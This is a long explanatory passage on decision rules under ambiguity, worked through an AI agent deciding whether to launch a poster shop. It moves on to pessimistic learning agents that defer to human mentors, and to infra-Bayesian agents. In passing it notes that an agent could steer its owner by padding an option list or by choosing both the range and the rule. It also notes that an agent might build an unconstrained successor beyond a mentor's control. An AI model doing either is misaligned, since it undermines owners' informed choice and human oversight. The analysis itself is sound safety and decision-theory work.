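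By these standards, a large company has little reason to use maximin on the poster shop, since it can bear a $10,000 loss and would be giving up a possible $20,000 gain. The choice is less clear for the owner whose savings total $15,000. They might find the loss hard to accept, which fits Rawls's last condition, but they would also care a good deal about a gain larger than their savings.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

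The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less one-sided rule in 1951. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and give each act the value

w × (its worst case) + (1 − w) × (its best case)

This rule is the same as the cautious rule when w = 1 and depends only on the best case when w = 0. Using the lowest and highest expected values in the table, Pilot is worth 2,000 − 2,500w and Launch is worth 8,000 − 15,000w. Launch ranks first if w is below 0.48, Pilot if w is between 0.48 and 0.8, and Hold if w is above 0.8.

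The classical version, which Nehring describes, uses the best and worst outcomes instead of expected values. Launch then stays ahead until w reaches 0.64. An owner with a weight of 0.55 would launch under the classical version and run the pilot under the expected-value version, so the owner needs to tell an agent both how pessimistic to be and which best and worst cases to compare.

Finding a basis for the weight is difficult. In this example, putting weight w on p = 0.1 and the rest on p = 0.6 gives the same expected values as assuming that p = 0.6 − 0.5w, so the switch at w = 0.48 is the same as the earlier switch at p = 0.36. An owner who can justify a weight might as well state a probability when all the options are ordinary investments in the same market. The equivalence would fail if the agent also had an option that paid off when demand was weak, such as buying stock from failing poster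 shops, because that option's worst case would be at p = 0.6.

### Regret

Savage, whose axioms require a single probability, also described a rule in 1951 that needs none, called minimax regret. An act's *regret* is the gap between what it yields and what the best available act would have yielded. The rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

There are two ways to measure the gap. The state-by-state version compares payoffs once demand is known. The version over a set of priors compares expected values for each admissible p:

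R(f) = max over P in C of [max over g of E_P[u(g)] − E_P[u(f)]]

With this menu the largest gap is always at one end of the range, so the owner only has to check p = 0.1 and p = 0.6.

| Option | Regret if demand is strong | Regret if demand is weak | Regret at p = 0.1 | Regret at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Pilot | 16,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Launch | 0 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0 |

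Calculated state by state, maximum regret is lowest for Launch, at $10,000, so the owner launches. Calculated over the set of priors, it is lowest for Pilot, at $6,000. The state-by-state version ignores the range of p, so the owner would launch even after learning that p was at most 0.15, when Launch has an expected loss of at least $5,500. The version over priors is much easier to defend whenever the owner knows anything about p.

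A drawback of both versions is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose the agent reports that the owner could borrow another $10,000 and open a bigger shop, which would earn $30,000 or lose $20,000. The bigger shop has an expected value of $10,000 at p = 0.6 and −$15,000 at p = 0.1. Its largest regret is $15,000, so it ranks last. But it is the best option at p = 0.6, which raises Pilot's regret there to $8,000. Launch's largest regret is still $7,000, so the owner now launches. In an open-ended decision the agent lists the options itself, so an agent biased towards launching could bring about that choice by adding a grandiose plan.

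Nehring thinks that a robust choice should depend on which options are available, and argues this with a version of Pascal's wager. A man called Blaise can live a secular life, worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. He can also follow one of many rival faiths, each worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. Any one faith looks attractive on its own. But it beats the secular life only if its god has a probability of at least 5 per cent, and Blaise has no reason to favour one god over another. With more than 20 faiths, the gods cannot all be that likely. Choosing one faith would mean treating its god as more likely than the others for no reason, so Nehring's Blaise stays secular.

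Minimax regret gives the same answer. With all the faiths on the menu, the largest regret is 19 for the secular life and 20 for any faith, so Blaise should choose the secular life. If only one faith is available, its largest regret falls to 1 and he should choose it. An agent with 40 equally plausible products, only one of which will sell, is in much the same position, and the number of rivals is a good reason to be wary of each. But adding the bigger poster shop to the menu gives no reason to think better of Launch. Nehring's argument therefore justifies some dependence on the menu, but not the switch from Pilot to Launch.

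### A penalty for straying from the best guess

An owner may have a best guess without trusting it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent designed a rule for this case, borrowing from engineers who build controls for machines they can model only roughly. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, write the rule as

V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + θ R(P‖Q) }

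Here Q is the best guess, and R is relative entropy, a measure of how far P is from Q. For a chance of p compared with a guess of q, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when the two agree. One can imagine an opponent who moves p to hurt the owner but faces a penalty that grows as p moves away from q. The number θ scales this penalty, and a low θ means the owner fears the guess may be badly wrong.

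*Entropy Penalization*, a set of notes on the subject, gives the probabilities at which the minimum falls. Substituting them into the formula leaves

V(f) = −θ ln E_Q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]

With a guess of 0.5 and a θ of $10,000, the opponent moves p down to about 0.05 for Launch, where the expected value is −$8,577. The penalty adds back $5,023, so Launch is worth about −$3,554. Less is at stake in Pilot, so the opponent moves p only to about 0.38. Pilot is then worth about +$1,191, so the owner runs the pilot.

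The answer depends heavily on θ. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the rule approaches ordinary expected utility as θ grows. In the poster example, the owner launches if θ is above about $30,000 and holds if it is below about $1,500, but few owners could say which figure describes them.

The basic rule has no firm limits, so the opponent could choose 0.05 for Launch, which is outside the owner's range. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) introduces a version that rules out some probabilities and applies the penalty to the rest. If only probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6 are allowed, Launch improves slightly to −$3,319 and Pilot stays the same.

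Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine a range with a penalty more cautiously. They start with a set of models that people have good reasons to take seriously, and allow that all of them may be wrong. In the example, the opponent can start from any guess in the range and incurs a penalty only for going beyond it. With the same θ, Pilot is worth about −$599 and Launch about −$9,002. Both figures are lower than under maxmin expected utility, and the owner holds.

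In their later paper *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about the prior, which here means how likely strong demand is, from doubt about the model itself. For example, strong demand might earn the shop only $12,000 because rivals cut their prices, and then even the right value of p would give the wrong answer. An agent that reports a careful range for p has dealt only with doubt about the prior.

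### When new information upsets a plan

Maxmin and similar rules run into problems when an agent makes a series of decisions and learns things in between, as it does when running a business. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that these problems undermine the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They worked through the examples in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). The examples are easiest to follow with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow.

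Suppose someone will win $10 if the ball is yellow, and may also name either red or black to win $10 on that colour. If they name black, they win on black or yellow, which has a two in three chance. If they name red, they win on red or yellow, which could have a chance as low as one in three. A maxmin chooser therefore plans to name black.

Before they name a colour, they learn that the ball is not yellow. They update every prior in their set, which puts the chance of red between one third and one, and the chance of black between zero and two thirds. Red now has the better worst case, so they name red. They knew in advance that they would switch if they heard this news. Economists call such a reversal *dynamic inconsistency*.

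Someone who does not see the reversal coming might pay a small fee to postpone the choice, planning to name black. They then name red, and have paid the fee for "red or yellow", which they could have had for nothing. Someone who does see it coming will refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free. Under maxmin they would pay up to $3.33, the difference between the worst-case values of the two plans, to avoid hearing it.

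A third sort of person sticks to the plan, which avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose yellow pays $10 only if the person has paid a fee beforehand. If the fee is $3, a maxmin chooser pays it and plans to name black. If the fee is $4, they don't pay and plan to name red. They then learn that the ball is not yellow. Whether they paid has no bearing on whether the ball is red or black, but they still name black if they paid and red if they didn't. Their choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics teachers tell their students to ignore.

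In Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's formal version of the sticking approach, people drop the priors that would make them abandon the plan. In the $3 game, the person who paid the fee discards every prior that gives black less than one chance in six, while someone who did not pay discards none. The same news therefore leaves them with different beliefs only because one of them paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as distorting beliefs to fit a decision.

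Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain’t bad* that people can have any two of three things they might want, but not all three. The three are to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to consider only what can still happen, and to carry out their plans. Siniscalchi thinks which one to give up is a matter of taste, as long as the person has thought about it and is content with the choice.

He also argues that someone who refuses the news is trading information against commitment, not showing a dislike of information. If they could bind themselves to a plan, free information would never hurt them, because they could always plan to ignore it. He changes the game to show this. Someone who chooses without the news can name "red or yellow" or black alone, and the better of these is worth at least $3.33. Someone who hears the news can name yellow when the ball is yellow and black when it is not,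 which would be worth $6.67. But without a way to bind themselves, they will name red when the ball is not yellow, which reduces the value to $3.33, so the lack of commitment exactly cancels the value of the information.

Siniscalchi is right that these outcomes involve no logical contradiction, and he agrees with his opponents that paying a fee for something available free is irrational. An owner has more reason than a decision theorist to object to the other two. If a maxmin agent declined a free market survey, the owner would probably call it a fault, whatever the agent's attitude to ambiguity. The owner can bind a software agent to a plan so that it can read the survey safely, but can then expect its later decisions to depend on money it has already spent.

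Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, points out that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments do not apply to several of the newer models of ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not comment on minimax regret or on the economist Truman Bewley's approach.

### Rules that leave some options unranked

In 1986, Bewley dropped completeness, the assumption that any two acts can be ranked. Under his rule, one act is better than another only if its expected utility is higher for every prior in the set. Pilot loses to Hold at p = 0.1 and beats it at p = 0.6, so neither is better. Launch can't be ranked against either of them for the same reason. Bewley added that people keep to the status quo unless another act is better by this rule. Here the status quo is leaving the money in the bank, so the owner chooses Hold.

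The result is the same as under maxmin, but for a different reason. If the pilot were already running, a Bewley owner would continue it, whereas a maxmin owner who could still stop at no cost would stop. The rule also works better when new information arrives. Someone who planned to name black in the urn game and treats that plan as the status quo would stick to it after learning that the ball is not yellow, because switching to red is better under some priors in the set and worse under others. Nehring considers this an advantage of Bewley's approach.

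*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the two rules. In its terms, a choice is objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior, as in Bewley's rule, and subjectively rational if its worst expected result across the priors is better, as in maxmin. Both rules can use the same set of priors. An agent could tell the owner whether an option is better on every admissible assumption or only looks safer. In the poster example, Hold only looks safer.

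The weakness of Bewley's rule is that its result depends on what counts as the status quo. For an agent told to build a profitable business, leaving the money in the bank indefinitely is hardly a neutral starting point.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that excludes options rather than selecting one. An act is admissible if it is best for at least one prior in the set. Hold is best at p = 0.1, Pilot at 0.3 and Launch at 0.5, so the rule excludes nothing here.

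Levi's rule would exclude some compromises, though. Suppose the agent adds a half-sized shop that earns $9,000 or loses $4,500. It has an expected profit of $3,600 at p = 0.6 and an expected loss of $3,150 at p = 0.1. Its largest regret over the range is $4,400, less than Pilot's, so minimax regret now favours it. Yet the half-sized shop is not the best choice at any value of p, so Levi would reject it. Someone who wants to limit the damage from a wrong guess would reply that being best for some p was never the aim. They disagree about whether a choice has to be best under at least one specific probability, and the evidence about posters can't settle that.

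### Doing well enough

In the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's approach, called *robust satisficing*, the owner names an acceptable result and then chooses the act that can tolerate the largest error in the best guess and still achieve it. Suppose the guess is again 0.5. If the owner only wants to avoid an expected loss, Hold is safe however wrong the guess is. If the owner needs an expected profit of $500, Hold cannot achieve it. Pilot achieves it as long as p is at least 0.3, so the guess can be 0.2 too high, while Launch needs p to be at least 0.35. Launch is more robust than Pilot when the required profit is above $800. At $1,000, for example, Pilot needs p to be at least 0.4, while Launch needs only about 0.37.

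Under this rule, a more demanding owner should therefore take the bolder option, even though the rule is meant to protect against error. This is reasonable if the target is real, such as a loan payment that the business must meet. If the target is arbitrary, the choice is too, although the rule makes it look principled. The rule also measures error from the best guess, so if that guess is far from the truth, an act that can withstand errors of 0.2 may still fail.

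Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for public problems such as water supply. Analysts propose a plan and simulate it under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations under which the plan does badly, then revise the plan and repeat. They do not need to agree on probabilities before they begin, and can wait to judge how likely the bad combinations are until they know which ones matter.

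For the poster shop, the agent could vary the payoffs as well as p. If strong demand earns only $12,000, Launch breaks even at a p of about 45 per cent instead of one third. The owner would then know that the chance of a price war matters nearly as much as demand. This method suits an AI agent because it can easily run thousands of such cases. But it can vary only the assumptions somebody has put into the model, and the people using it still have to decide how much failure they will accept.

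### Choosing the range and the rule

The rules' recommendations differ most when the range is wide. The next table shows what happens as evidence raises the bottom of the range while the top stays at 0.6.

| Rule | p from 0.1 to 0.6 | p from 0.25 to 0.6 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Hold | Pilot | Launch |
| Hurwicz, weight of one half, on expected values | Pilot | Launch | Launch |
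| Minimax regret over the priors | Pilot | Launch | Launch |
| Bewley, with Hold as the status quo | Hold | Pilot | Launch |
| Levi | Any of the three | Pilot or Launch | Launch |

All five rules lead to Launch once p is known to be at least 0.4, but the choice of rule matters a great deal for the other two ranges. Raising the bottom of the range affects the decision at least as much as changing the rule does, since it moves a maxmin owner from Hold to Launch without changing the owner's attitude to ambiguity.

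The owner therefore needs to know how the agent arrived at the range. A set of priors requires two exact numbers, the ends of the range, even though it is meant to spare people from inventing one exact probability. If the bottom of the range is 0.19, Pilot's lowest expected value is −$50 and a maxmin owner holds. If the bottom is 0.21, the lowest expected value is +$50 and the owner runs the pilot. No evidence about an untried line of posters could distinguish 0.19 from 0.21. The sensible response is to recalculate with slightly different ends and treat the decision as close if the answer changes.

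An agent that sets both the range and the rule can justify almost any decision. It could hold and cite the worst case, or launch and cite regret, and the math would be correct either way. The right rule depends on how much the owner minds a loss compared with a missed gain, which the agent cannot learn from market research. The owner should therefore choose the rule before seeing which option it favours. The agent is often better placed to propose the range because it can read more of the evidence, but the owner can require it to explain why p could not fall below or above that range. Sunstein similarly thinks that the hardest regulatory cases require somebody to make a judgment that decision theory cannot supply.

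## Learning agents that plan for the worst case

The decision rules in the last section start from a range of probabilities that somebody has already chosen. An agent that runs a business for months could build its own set of possibilities, narrow it as evidence comes in, and plan for the worst case at each step. Researchers have designed such agents within *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

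### Sets of models around a simulation

Engineers often start from a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the states the world can be in and gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. In *robust* reinforcement learning they don't fully trust these probabilities, so they let them vary within a fixed distance, which *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) calls a robustness budget. The agent then looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that does best against the least favourable model in the set. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value of a policy π as

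J(π) = min over P in the set of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. This is maxmin expected utility applied to a stream of rewards. If a shop's simulation gives each delivery a 10 per cent chance of arriving late and the budget is 5 percentage points, the agent plans for 15 per cent and keeps more stock.

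The theory of these problems is well developed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a seemingly harder problem, in which transition probabilities are redrawn every period from an unknown distribution, reduces to the ordinary robust one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives a method for uncertainty sets built from several simulators, such as those used in supply chains and portfolio management. The method needs about four times as many samples to halve its error.

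But these methods need a good simulation, and nobody has one for an untried line of posters. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also object that the probabilities must be roughly right everywhere. Getting them right would require observing every failure the agent is supposed to avoid.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's own agent needs no simulation. It starts with a long list of world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and gives each model a prior weight. It also has a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

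1. It updates the weights of the models by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the models in order of weight until they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
3. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of those models gives it, and picks the plan for which this figure is highest. That figure is the *pessimistic value*.
4. It draws one world model at random according to the weights, draws a guess about the mentor's behaviour in the same way, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

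The number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. An agent with a β of 0.95 ignores only the least likely models, which together hold less than 5 per cent of the weight.

Suppose the poster shop already sells a few designs and the agent is considering a new line. In this small example, the agent has three models and looks one month ahead. A good month earns 1 and a bad month earns almost nothing, so each figure below is both the chance of a good month and the expected reward.

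| Model | Weight | Old designs | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buyers want novelty | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B: buyers prefer the old designs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C: like A, but the new line leads to a ruinous lawsuit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

An agent that maximized expected reward would launch the new line immediately, since it is worth 0.51 on average and the old designs 0.43. A pessimistic agent with a β of 0.85 keeps C in the set in the first month, because A and B cover only 0.8 of the weight. The worst case is then 0.4 for the old designs and 0 for the new line, so the agent plans to keep selling the old designs.

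The agent then considers the mentor, and it is sure the mentor would launch the new line. Half the time, the agent draws model A, in which the mentor would earn 0.9. This is 0.5 more than the pessimistic value, so the mentor takes over if the random margin is below 0.5. If the margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that happens a quarter of the time. In models B and C, the mentor would earn less than the pessimistic value of 0.4, so the mentor does not take over. The overall probability that the mentor takes over is therefore 12.5 per cent.

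If the mentor does not take over, the agent sells the old designs and learns nothing about the lawsuit, because A and C make the same predictions until somebody launches the new line. Suppose instead that the mentor takes over, launches the line and has a good month. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to that result, which leaves 0.45 for A, 0.06 for B and 0 for C. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

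In the second month, A alone covers more than 0.85. The agent now values the new line at 0.9, so it continues the line without help. With a β of 0.95, B would still be in the set and the agent would go back to the old designs unless the mentor stepped in again. With a β of 0.4, only A would have been in the set from the start, and the agent would have launched in the first month despite a one-in-five chance of ruin.

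### What the pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent hands a decision to the mentor falls to zero. The agent need not copy the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of a half, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

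Their safety result covers any event that has never happened before, as long as a sufficiently simple program could recognize it. For any such event E,

chance that the agent causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior weight of a model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. In the example, if A is the true model and E is launching the new line, C is that model. While it stays in the set, the agent either avoids E or leaves the choice to the mentor. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, because a rich enough list of models includes one in which E ends all reward.

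The bound is weak unless β is very close to one. In the example, w is 0.2, so a β of 0.85 guarantees only that the chance is at most 75 per cent, while a β of 0.999 lowers that limit to 0.5 per cent. On a realistic list, w might be one in a million, and guaranteeing a chance below 1 per cent would then require a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period, which should concentrate the weight on accurate models.

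A β that high can make the agent too pessimistic to act. For almost any action, a rich list of models contains one in which that action is fatal. If all these models are in the set, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the mentor has to make every decision. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They prove that their agent eventually stops deferring to the mentor, but they have no bound on how long that takes, and a shop with $10,000 might run out of money first.

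The proofs also assume that the true world is on the list. Suppose the real danger is that the payment company will freeze the shop's account if sales triple, and none of the three models includes this. After the mentor's good month, the agent would continue the new line without caution, because it is pessimistic only about the dangers in its models. Cohen and Hutter make the assumption harmless by letting the list include every world that a computer could simulate, but no real machine could run an agent with a list that long.

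### How much the mentor has to know

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how far an agent can reduce its reliance on a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn from examples, the rate of asking and the shortfall from the mentor's performance can both approach zero.

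This is encouraging for tasks the owner already does well, but less useful for an owner who has never sold a poster and hopes the agent will do better. Cohen and Hutter's mentor may be anyone whose behaviour is on the agent's list of guesses, so "at least as good as the mentor" may be a low standard. Safety also depends on the mentor. If C had been the true model, the mentor's launch would have ruined the business, and the theorem would still have held because the agent did not cause the disaster.

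Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler agent that has several mentors and uses a single prior instead of a worst case over a set. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, a huge loss that it never experiences. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and possibly a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of carrying on falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 999 at every future step is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

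The agent does at least as well as its best mentor except at a share of steps that shrinks over time. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before one of the mentors does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event.

They acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor can achieve something, the rule may prevent the agent from achieving it too. That is a serious drawback for an agent whose job is to find a business nobody else has thought of. The agent might also build a successor that the rule does not constrain, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one is an idealized design that no computer could run exactly.

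### Worlds larger than the agent

A poster shop's market contains customers, rival shops and other AI agents, some with as much computing power as the shop's own agent. The shop's agent doesn't have enough computing power to work out what an exact model of that market predicts. If a rival's agent is also trying to predict the shop's agent, an exact model of the rival would have to include the rival's model of the shop's agent, which would include that agent's model of the rival, and so on.

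Bayesian learning can keep producing bad forecasts, however much data the agent gets, when none of the models it considers is true. Suppose an agent assumes that good and bad months occur independently at some fixed rate, but they come in runs that double in length (one good month, two bad, four good, eight bad, and so on). At the end of each long run, the agent puts the probability of another month of the same kind at about two-thirds, just before a longer run of the opposite kind begins.

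The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed an approach called *infra-Bayesianism* for agents in this position. She and a pseudonymous co-author, Diffractor, introduced it online in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each hypothesis describes only part of the world. Their example is a sequence in which every other digit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions for which that is true, whatever the remaining digits are. A shop's agent might have the hypothesis that at least 40 posters will sell in December regardless of what rivals do. The agent values a policy by the worst case in the set, and Kosoy and Diffractor call whatever chooses that worst case "Murphy".

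This agent needs an unusual way of updating, because of the problem from the last section in which a maxmin chooser abandons a plan after learning that Ellsberg's ball is not yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record, for each distribution in its set, of what its plan would have earned in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose it will win $10 if the ball is yellow and planned to name black. Write y for the probability of yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it adds 10y to the value of each option:

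naming black: 10y + 10(2/3 − y) = 6.67, whatever y is

naming red: 10y + 3.33, which could be as low as 3.33

It therefore sticks to black. In Siniscalchi's terms, it also considers outcomes that can no longer happen, so its choices can depend on sunk costs.

### What infra-Bayesians have proved and built

Most of the proofs concern *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis assigns each machine a set of probability distributions. Regret is the shortfall from the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is a lower standard than the best choice in hindsight. The paper proves that the learner's total regret over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

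*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these results to reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. One suggested application is an AI that manages a share portfolio while other traders study its behaviour and try to profit from it. If conditions are better than the worst case, the learner's average reward eventually roughly matches or exceeds the best guarantee offered by any true hypothesis on its list. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related prediction problem in which a learner may give several answers at once. The number of unavoidable mistakes either stays roughly constant, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

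The agent's list of hypotheses must still include a true one, although that hypothesis can now be partial. The hypothesis that anything might happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so the agent needs a true hypothesis that is also informative. Finding such a hypothesis for a new business is much of the original problem.

Computation is also an obstacle. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient learner for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any efficient method to solve every case. For example, if the set of outcomes is a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the best choice is hard to compute even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis.

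*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent. The agent chose between two slot machines, one that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and one that paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

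| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did terribly when its prior was badly wrong. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was equivalent to choosing the worse machine 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian. The experiment also puts the Bayesian agent at a disadvantage, because a rough guess at the danger would have been enough for it to avoid the trap. The reported regrets imply that the trapped machine lost an average of 9.6 per pull in a risky world, whereas the better machine gained 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of more than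 about 4 per cent would therefore avoid the better machine once it knew which one that was.

In another test by Aryal and colleagues, each machine's odds could change every round within known limits, from 0.3 to 0.7 for one and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the machine with the higher minimum odds, and would have done so even if the other had paid better for a long time. This is correct if an opponent may be setting a trap, but a shop that ignored a year of good sales for the same reason would lose money. So far, the implementation handles only small problems in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next.

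### Agents built on language models

The AI agents that companies sell today run on language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further on tasks and human preferences. A language model does not keep an explicit list of weighted world models or compute the worst case across them, and it has no built-in rule that hands control to a mentor when the estimated value falls below a set level.

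Developers often penalize a model during training for straying too far from an earlier version that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a penalty based on ordinary Bayesian imitation rules out only actions that the imitator predicts with confidence a person would never take. A pessimistic imitator would support the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do", but the version in the paper requires too much computation to be practical.

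An owner can tell an agent to assume the worst and ask for help when unsure. This may improve the agent's decisions, but the guarantees in this section would not apply. The owner could also write a program that prompts the language model for ten scenarios, calculates each plan's worst result, and stops if that result is too low. The program would enforce the stopping rule, but the scenarios and payoffs would still come from the language model, and the proofs don't cover a danger missing from all ten scenarios.

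## Unlisted possibilities and entrepreneurial discovery

Suppose the agent decides to sell posters made from photographs in old museum catalogues. It lists two outcomes, strong and weak demand, and puts the chance of strong demand between 0.1 and 0.6. Neither the agent nor the owner has considered that a museum might claim rights in the photographs and force the shop to withdraw every poster. Widening the range to run from 0 to 1 would not help, because every prior in the set would still divide all its probability between strong and weak demand. Maxmin expected utility protects the owner only against the worst case on the list, so it offers no protection against a museum's claim.

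Being unaware of an event is different from thinking it impossible. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it will not happen and would bet everything they own against it. Someone unaware of the event has never thought about its opposite either, so they would not think to bet on either side.

### Revising beliefs when the list grows

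Bayes' rule doesn't help when the museum's letter arrives, because it can't add a possibility to the list. It only rules out listed possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule for updating probabilities when the list grows.

A list of possible states can be built from acts and consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine. Adding a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the original four states splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

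Columbus could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have listed the discovery of a continent, which was a new consequence. Option trading was a new act with familiar consequences, because people already knew about making and losing money. People can also learn that a familiar act has a familiar consequence they had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever.

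Karni and Vierø assume that people maximize expected utility both before and after a discovery. They also assume that a discovery does not change how people rank gambles with known odds, or how they rank two acts that differ only in the old states. It follows that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

Suppose the agent starts with a single prior that gives strong demand a 40 per cent chance and weak demand 60 per cent. It then learns about the museum, whose claim would close the shop before demand mattered. If it gives the claim a probability of 10 per cent, strong demand falls to 36 per cent and weak demand to 54 per cent. If it gives the claim 50 per cent, they fall to 20 and 30 per cent. The ratio of strong to weak demand stays at two to three in both cases.

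The owner mainly wants to know how likely the claim is, and the theory does not determine that. If a claim would cost the whole $10,000, launching is worth $800 when the probability of a claim is 10 per cent and −$4,000 when it is 50 per cent. Launching stops being worthwhile at about 17 per cent. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either, and that both numbers have to be inferred from the person's choices. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an agent that is still trying to make the choice cannot infer the probability from it.

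Someone may also suspect that the list has gaps before finding one. Karni and Vierø describe a model by the economist Asen Kochov in which such a person has a set of priors over the events they can foresee, and revises it as they understand the situation better. A wide range for p may therefore partly reflect a suspicion that something is missing. Karni and Vierø (2016) later derive from a person's choices both a probability of discovering something they cannot yet describe and a utility for it. The utility gives an agent a value to multiply by the probability of its "anything else" entry. However, the two numbers measure how much the person hopes for or fears surprises, which may have little to do with how often surprises happen.

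### Whether to keep the old odds

Schipper asks why anyone should keep the old ratios after learning that the list behind them was defective. He shows that even slight doubt about a prior can change them. Suppose an agent has 90 per cent confidence in a prior that makes strong and weak demand equally likely, and 10 per cent in one that makes strong demand twice as likely as weak. It acts on whichever prior it trusts most. When it learns that the museum may object, it finds ten ways to extend the first prior to cover this, and gives each 9 per cent confidence. If it finds only one way to extend the second, that extension keeps the full 10 per cent, and the agent now treats strong demand as twice as likely as weak. The ratio changes only because the agent acts on a single prior. If it averaged over all the priors, weighted by confidence, the ratio would stay the same.

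The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise the more basic objection that a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they are planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

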